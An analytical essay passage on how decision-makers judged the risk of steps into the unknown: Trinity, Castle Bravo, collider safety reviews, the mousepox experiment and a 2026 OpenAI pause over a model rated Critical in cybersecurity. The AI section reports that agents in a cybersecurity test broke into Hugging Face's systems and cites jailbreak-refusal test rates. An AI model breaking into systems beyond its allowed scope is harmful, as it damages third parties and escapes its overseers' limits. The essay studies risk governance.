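The report mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because its argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. The physicists had also been wrong about a similar question. According to Bethe, they thought in 1942 that an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and later found that this was very difficult. That error made fusion look easier than it was, so a similar error about nitrogen would have exaggerated the danger.

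Historians can't be sure what rule Compton applied. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), she reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths and the second to about 770. In the same interview, Compton said that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run the chance of ending humanity, which sounds more like refusing any risk.

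Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. In 2000, he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton would have had strong reasons to correct a false report and apparently never did. But Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Bethe said Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's. The figure is therefore better evidence of what one senior official might have accepted than of how large the risk was.

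Bethe had been more guarded just after the war. Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Both statements can be reasonable, because ignition is impossible if the assumptions in the calculation are right, but only very unlikely once we allow for a mistake in them.

The Trinity test went ahead and the air did not ignite. This is almost no evidence about Compton's number, because at a risk of three in a million the test would almost always have ended safely. The calculation is more informative. The physicists did not have to estimate the probability of disaster if they could show that the reaction would die out even under assumptions chosen to favour it. That method works only when people understand the mechanism well enough to know which assumptions are pessimistic.

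### Castle Bravo, 1954

Nine years later, scientists from the same laboratory underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the central forecast.

The range was too narrow because the model left out the lithium-7 reaction, an omission Ord and colleagues use as an example of model error. If a board had asked how likely a yield above 8 megatons was, the answer would have been based on the same model.

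In 1952, the United States had tested a much bulkier hydrogen device that yielded 10.4 megatons. A simple guess that Bravo would match it would have been about 30 percent too low, compared with 60 percent for the designers' forecast. Bravo was only 1.4 times as powerful as the earlier device, so it might not count as much of a jump by the measure AI Impacts uses. The people nearby were unprepared because their precautions depended on the designers' forecast.

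The planners had no published limit on the acceptable chance of an unexpectedly large yield. They kept ships out of a danger zone and relied on the wind to carry radioactive fallout away from inhabited islands. Shortly before the test, the wind forecast became less favourable, but the commanders went ahead.

Fallout reached Rongelap, about 100 miles to the east, and Utirik, further away. American forces evacuated the inhabitants after two to three days, and many of them later developed thyroid disease. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. The United States greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests.

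The same error in yield matters more for some harms than for others. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so an explosion 2.5 times as large as predicted does that damage only about 36 percent further away. A safety distance of one and a half times the predicted radius would have been enough for the blast. Fallout grows roughly in proportion to the energy released by fission, and the wind can carry it hundreds of miles, so the same margin can be useless against it.

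Later tests in the series suggest that the forecasts were poor in general. Castle Romeo, fired on 27 March, yielded 11 megatons after an original forecast of about 4. Like Bravo, it contained lithium-7, so the two underestimates had a common cause. Castle Koon, a different design, yielded about 0.11 megatons instead of the expected 1. The common cause of the Bravo and Romeo errors matters most for a risk budget, because a board that treated them as independent would have underestimated the chance that both yields would exceed their forecasts.

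Bravo shows that the true outcome can fall outside experts' stated range even when they understand the basic theory and have tested similar devices. One test can't show how often that happens. Everyone involved also knew they were setting off an enormous bomb, so Bravo isn't an example of a small project that grew unexpectedly.

### Particle colliders, 1999 and after

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the public alarm partly to the physicist Frank Wilczek's reply to people who had asked whether the machine could create a black hole. Wilczek tried to calm that fear, but he also discussed another possible disaster, which he considered "not plausible", and questions about it spread through the press.

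This disaster involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek became one of four physicists who reviewed the danger.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, first questioned how people were measuring the step. The total energy of a RHIC collision would be higher than at any existing accelerator. But a batter hitting a baseball involves far more energy than that, and only energy concentrated in a tiny volume could trigger new phenomena. Other machines had already collided quarks and similar particles at higher energies than RHIC would reach, so by that measure RHIC was not a step up. Its new feature was the number of quarks in each collision.

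The reviewers then listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster and gave reasons to think each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, a collision would have to be able to produce a lump, and the lump's most stable form would have to be negatively charged.

They also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with matter all the time. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. An earlier calculation had found about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing the first number by the second gives a limit of 2 × 10^−36 on the chance of a third feared disaster, in which a collision would make empty space collapse into a different state.

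The argument was less straightforward for strangelets. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times without destroying it. But a strangelet made on the Moon would move at high speed and might break up when it hit other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore made assumptions under which the Moon's survival was not evidence of safety, and considered collisions between cosmic rays in space instead. Some of these would produce slow strangelets, which stars would later sweep up. A dangerous one would destroy its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. From the observed rate of supernovae, they calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth quickly was below 2 in 100 million over ten years.

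Their limit also had a gap, because a strangelet might live long enough to do harm on Earth but decay in space before reaching a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that "the DDH bound evaporates" in that case (DDH stands for the three physicists' initials). They also argue that these loopholes do not make strangelets any more likely. No limit would hold if critics could assume whatever physics they liked. The reviewers relied mainly on theory.

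Kent objected to the inference that a chance of 2 in 100 million was negligible. With about 6 billion people alive, that chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. The table applies the same calculation to several of the published limits for a ten-year run.

| Basis for the limit | Chance of catastrophe below | Expected deaths below |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, a cautious case in the first version of the review | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
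| Survival of the Moon, the most cautious case after revision | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Rate of supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, the least cautious case after revision | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

The first version of the review had described the limit in the top row as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. At a chance of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one, so the limit would allow about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

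Kent compared these figures with the rules for exposing the public to radiation. He calculated that, even ignoring future generations, the same standard would require a risk of global catastrophe no higher than about 10^−15 a year. With 6 billion people alive, that is one expected death in about 170,000 years. The limit from supernovae, spread over ten years, is two million times higher.

These are upper limits, as Kent stresses, and the real risk could be far smaller or zero. He objected to the claim that the limits alone were reassuring enough, but did not argue that RHIC was dangerous or assess the theoretical case for its safety. He was right about the claim, and Jaffe and colleagues withdrew it. In their revised review, they expressly decline to choose an acceptable probability or to weigh probability against the severity of the harm.

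That left Brookhaven's officials with a scientific conclusion that disaster was "firmly excluded", but no stated rule or agreed figure for judging the remaining doubt. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original review, and he knew of no effort to seek authorisation again after the revision. He wanted people other than the scientists with a stake in the work to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he argued that even a one-in-a-million chance of error in a safety argument was alarmingly high when the whole world was at stake, and called for a separate group to look for flaws.

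RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and no disaster followed. Part of the case for its safety had been Wilczek's argument that accelerators of the time could not make black holes. By the time CERN, the European physics laboratory, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind that argument, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes. In some newer theories, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but that expectation was also theoretical.

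In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined what would happen if black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did not evaporate. The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions was not enough to show that the LHC was safe, because black holes made by cosmic rays would be fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a few of those made by the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. In the remaining scenarios, they would take billions of years to consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. The LHC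 produced its first collisions in 2009, without disaster.

One premise of a safety argument had therefore failed within about ten years, but other physicists found a new argument for the same conclusion. This supports Kent's request for people whose job is to look for flaws. As with the Trinity test, the safe outcome adds very little evidence about whether the decision was sound.

### Mousepox, 2001

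In the late 1990s, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were looking for a way to control the mice that periodically ruin Australian crops. They planned to use an altered mousepox virus as a contagious contraceptive. Mousepox infects mice but not people. The project had a modest aim and budget, and its starting material posed little danger.

The researchers expected their altered viruses to make mice infertile, but one virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated. The immediate danger was small because the virus could not infect people and stayed in the laboratory. The larger worry was that somebody might alter a human virus, such as smallpox, in a similar way and weaken the protection vaccines give.

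The researchers don't appear to have estimated the chance of such a result beforehand. In a 2001 letter, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued that the team could have foreseen it. If so, a reviewer who had searched for the relevant earlier findings might have warned the team. But those findings are much easier to pick out once the result is known, so the letter doesn't show that an ordinary review would have found them in time.

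The rules that applied were mainly about containment, so a safety committee asked whether the laboratory could keep a modified organism from escaping. Mousepox is a low-risk virus by that standard, and a larger biological effect would not have changed the answer much. The usual review did not cover whether the result itself could help someone do harm.

That question came up only afterwards, when the team had to decide whether to publish. Publishing would warn governments and other researchers, but a malicious reader could also learn from it that this kind of change was possible. The researchers consulted officials and chose to publish. *New Scientist* reported the story in January 2001, and the scientific paper appeared the next month.

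The case led mostly to institutional changes. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council used it as a leading example in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee recommended that reviewers check seven kinds of experiment for possible misuse before the work began and again before publication. The US government set up an advisory board on research open to misuse. These reforms moved attention from the size and purpose of a project to the kind of result it might produce.

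Part of this step's size is still unknown. The team measured what the virus did to mice, but nobody can ethically test whether a similar change would have the same effect in people, so researchers can only infer how far the work is from a point that would be dangerous to humans.

The case clearly shows that a small project can take a large step, but not how often this happens. Thousands of other experiments on animal viruses have produced nothing alarming, and few people outside the field have heard of them.

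### GPT-6 Astra, 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a rule for dangerous models before the company needed one. It describes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, an AI model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

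OpenAI expected models to reach this level eventually. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released before Astra, was also High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, based on early test results for Astra from the previous few days and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level.

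OpenAI did not publish a probability. The framework's general rule is to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a level. In August, OpenAI acted on a weaker condition, which was that it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

A numerical example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose that a developer thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being Critical, and that "ruled out" means a chance below 1 percent. A weak test misses half of all Critical models, and a strong test misses 5 percent. Neither test ever mistakes a lesser model for a Critical one.

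| What the developer has learned | Chance that the model is Critical | Pause if probably Critical | Pause if Critical can't be ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10 percent | No | Yes |
| Weak test finds nothing | 5.3 percent | No | Yes |
| Strong test finds nothing | 0.6 percent | No | No |
| Either test finds a Critical capability | 100 percent | Yes | Yes |

The rule in the third column lets a developer avoid a pause by testing badly, while the rule in the last column makes bad testing lead to a pause, which gives the developer a reason to build better tests. The last rule also causes many false alarms. With only the weak test available, the developer would pause work on all 90 of the harmless models in every hundred. If a model has a 5.3 percent chance of being Critical, a pause that removes the danger is worthwhile when a Critical model without safeguards would do more than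 19 times as much harm as the pause. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so this threshold is easy to meet if a Critical model without safeguards would probably cause harm on that scale.

The rule is hard for outsiders to check unless the developer gives a figure. No test can rule out a capability completely, and the framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. Depending on how strictly someone reads the rule, they could therefore invoke it for almost every new model or never.

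OpenAI responded by pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while letting compliant work continue. Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", but hopefully not too long.

A separate incident had already slowed the company down. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model could do harm during testing, before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for its latest models intended for release. The largest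 planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold at that point. Since both events influenced the company, we can't attribute the whole delay to the "cannot rule out" rule.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was partway through rewriting it, eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might already have reached Critical.

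On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In expert-led tests, it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

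The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, so the limits restricted access to the capability without removing it.

The written rule requires safeguards but sets no ceiling on capability. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had a similar structure. It allowed further development of models that scored "high" or below and release of those that scored "medium" or below, but it used the scores after safeguards were applied. Under either version, a very large step can go ahead if the company considers the protection good enough.

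Later events fit that reading. At the end of September, Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that the company had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra trained for security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that this model is also Critical and at first available only to approved customers. It scored 48.5 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. It also found 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. A longer pause would have delayed these benefits, so they belong in the calculation too.

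The early warning about Astra proved correct, because OpenAI reached a firm finding of Critical 25 days later. One correct warning doesn't show how often the rule would produce false ones. We also can't tell whether the pause prevented any harm. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wrote the rule, ran many of the tests, judged the safeguards sufficient and stood to profit from the release.

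This decision also came at a later stage than the Trinity and collider decisions. The physicists could refuse the step before anyone took it. OpenAI had already trained a version of Astra when it found that it could not exclude a Critical level, so the rule could restrict only further training, testing and release. The rule offers no protection against a step that does harm during training or before the first tests.

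### What case reports leave out

Writers choose cases because something notable happened or because somebody feared it would. Castle Bravo, which exceeded its forecast, is famous, but few people have heard of Castle Koon, which fell short of its forecast by a larger factor. Suppose 10 projects out of 10,000 end in a dangerous surprise, and writers describe all 10 of them but only 5 of the rest. Two thirds of the reports will then concern a dangerous surprise, although the true rate is one in a thousand. A board can use such reports to learn how forecasts fail, for example because a forecast omitted a reaction or a review covered only containment, but not to estimate how often they fail.

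The worst outcomes are missing for another reason. Nobody would have survived to report that Trinity had ignited the atmosphere or that a collider had destroyed the Earth. People could report Castle Bravo and the mousepox result because the harm was limited, and they could probably have reported a serious cyberattack by an AI model too. If ten experiments had each carried a 10 percent chance of ending the world, humanity would have had about a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. The survivors would have found ten reports of experiments that ended safely, just as they would have if the experiments had carried no risk.
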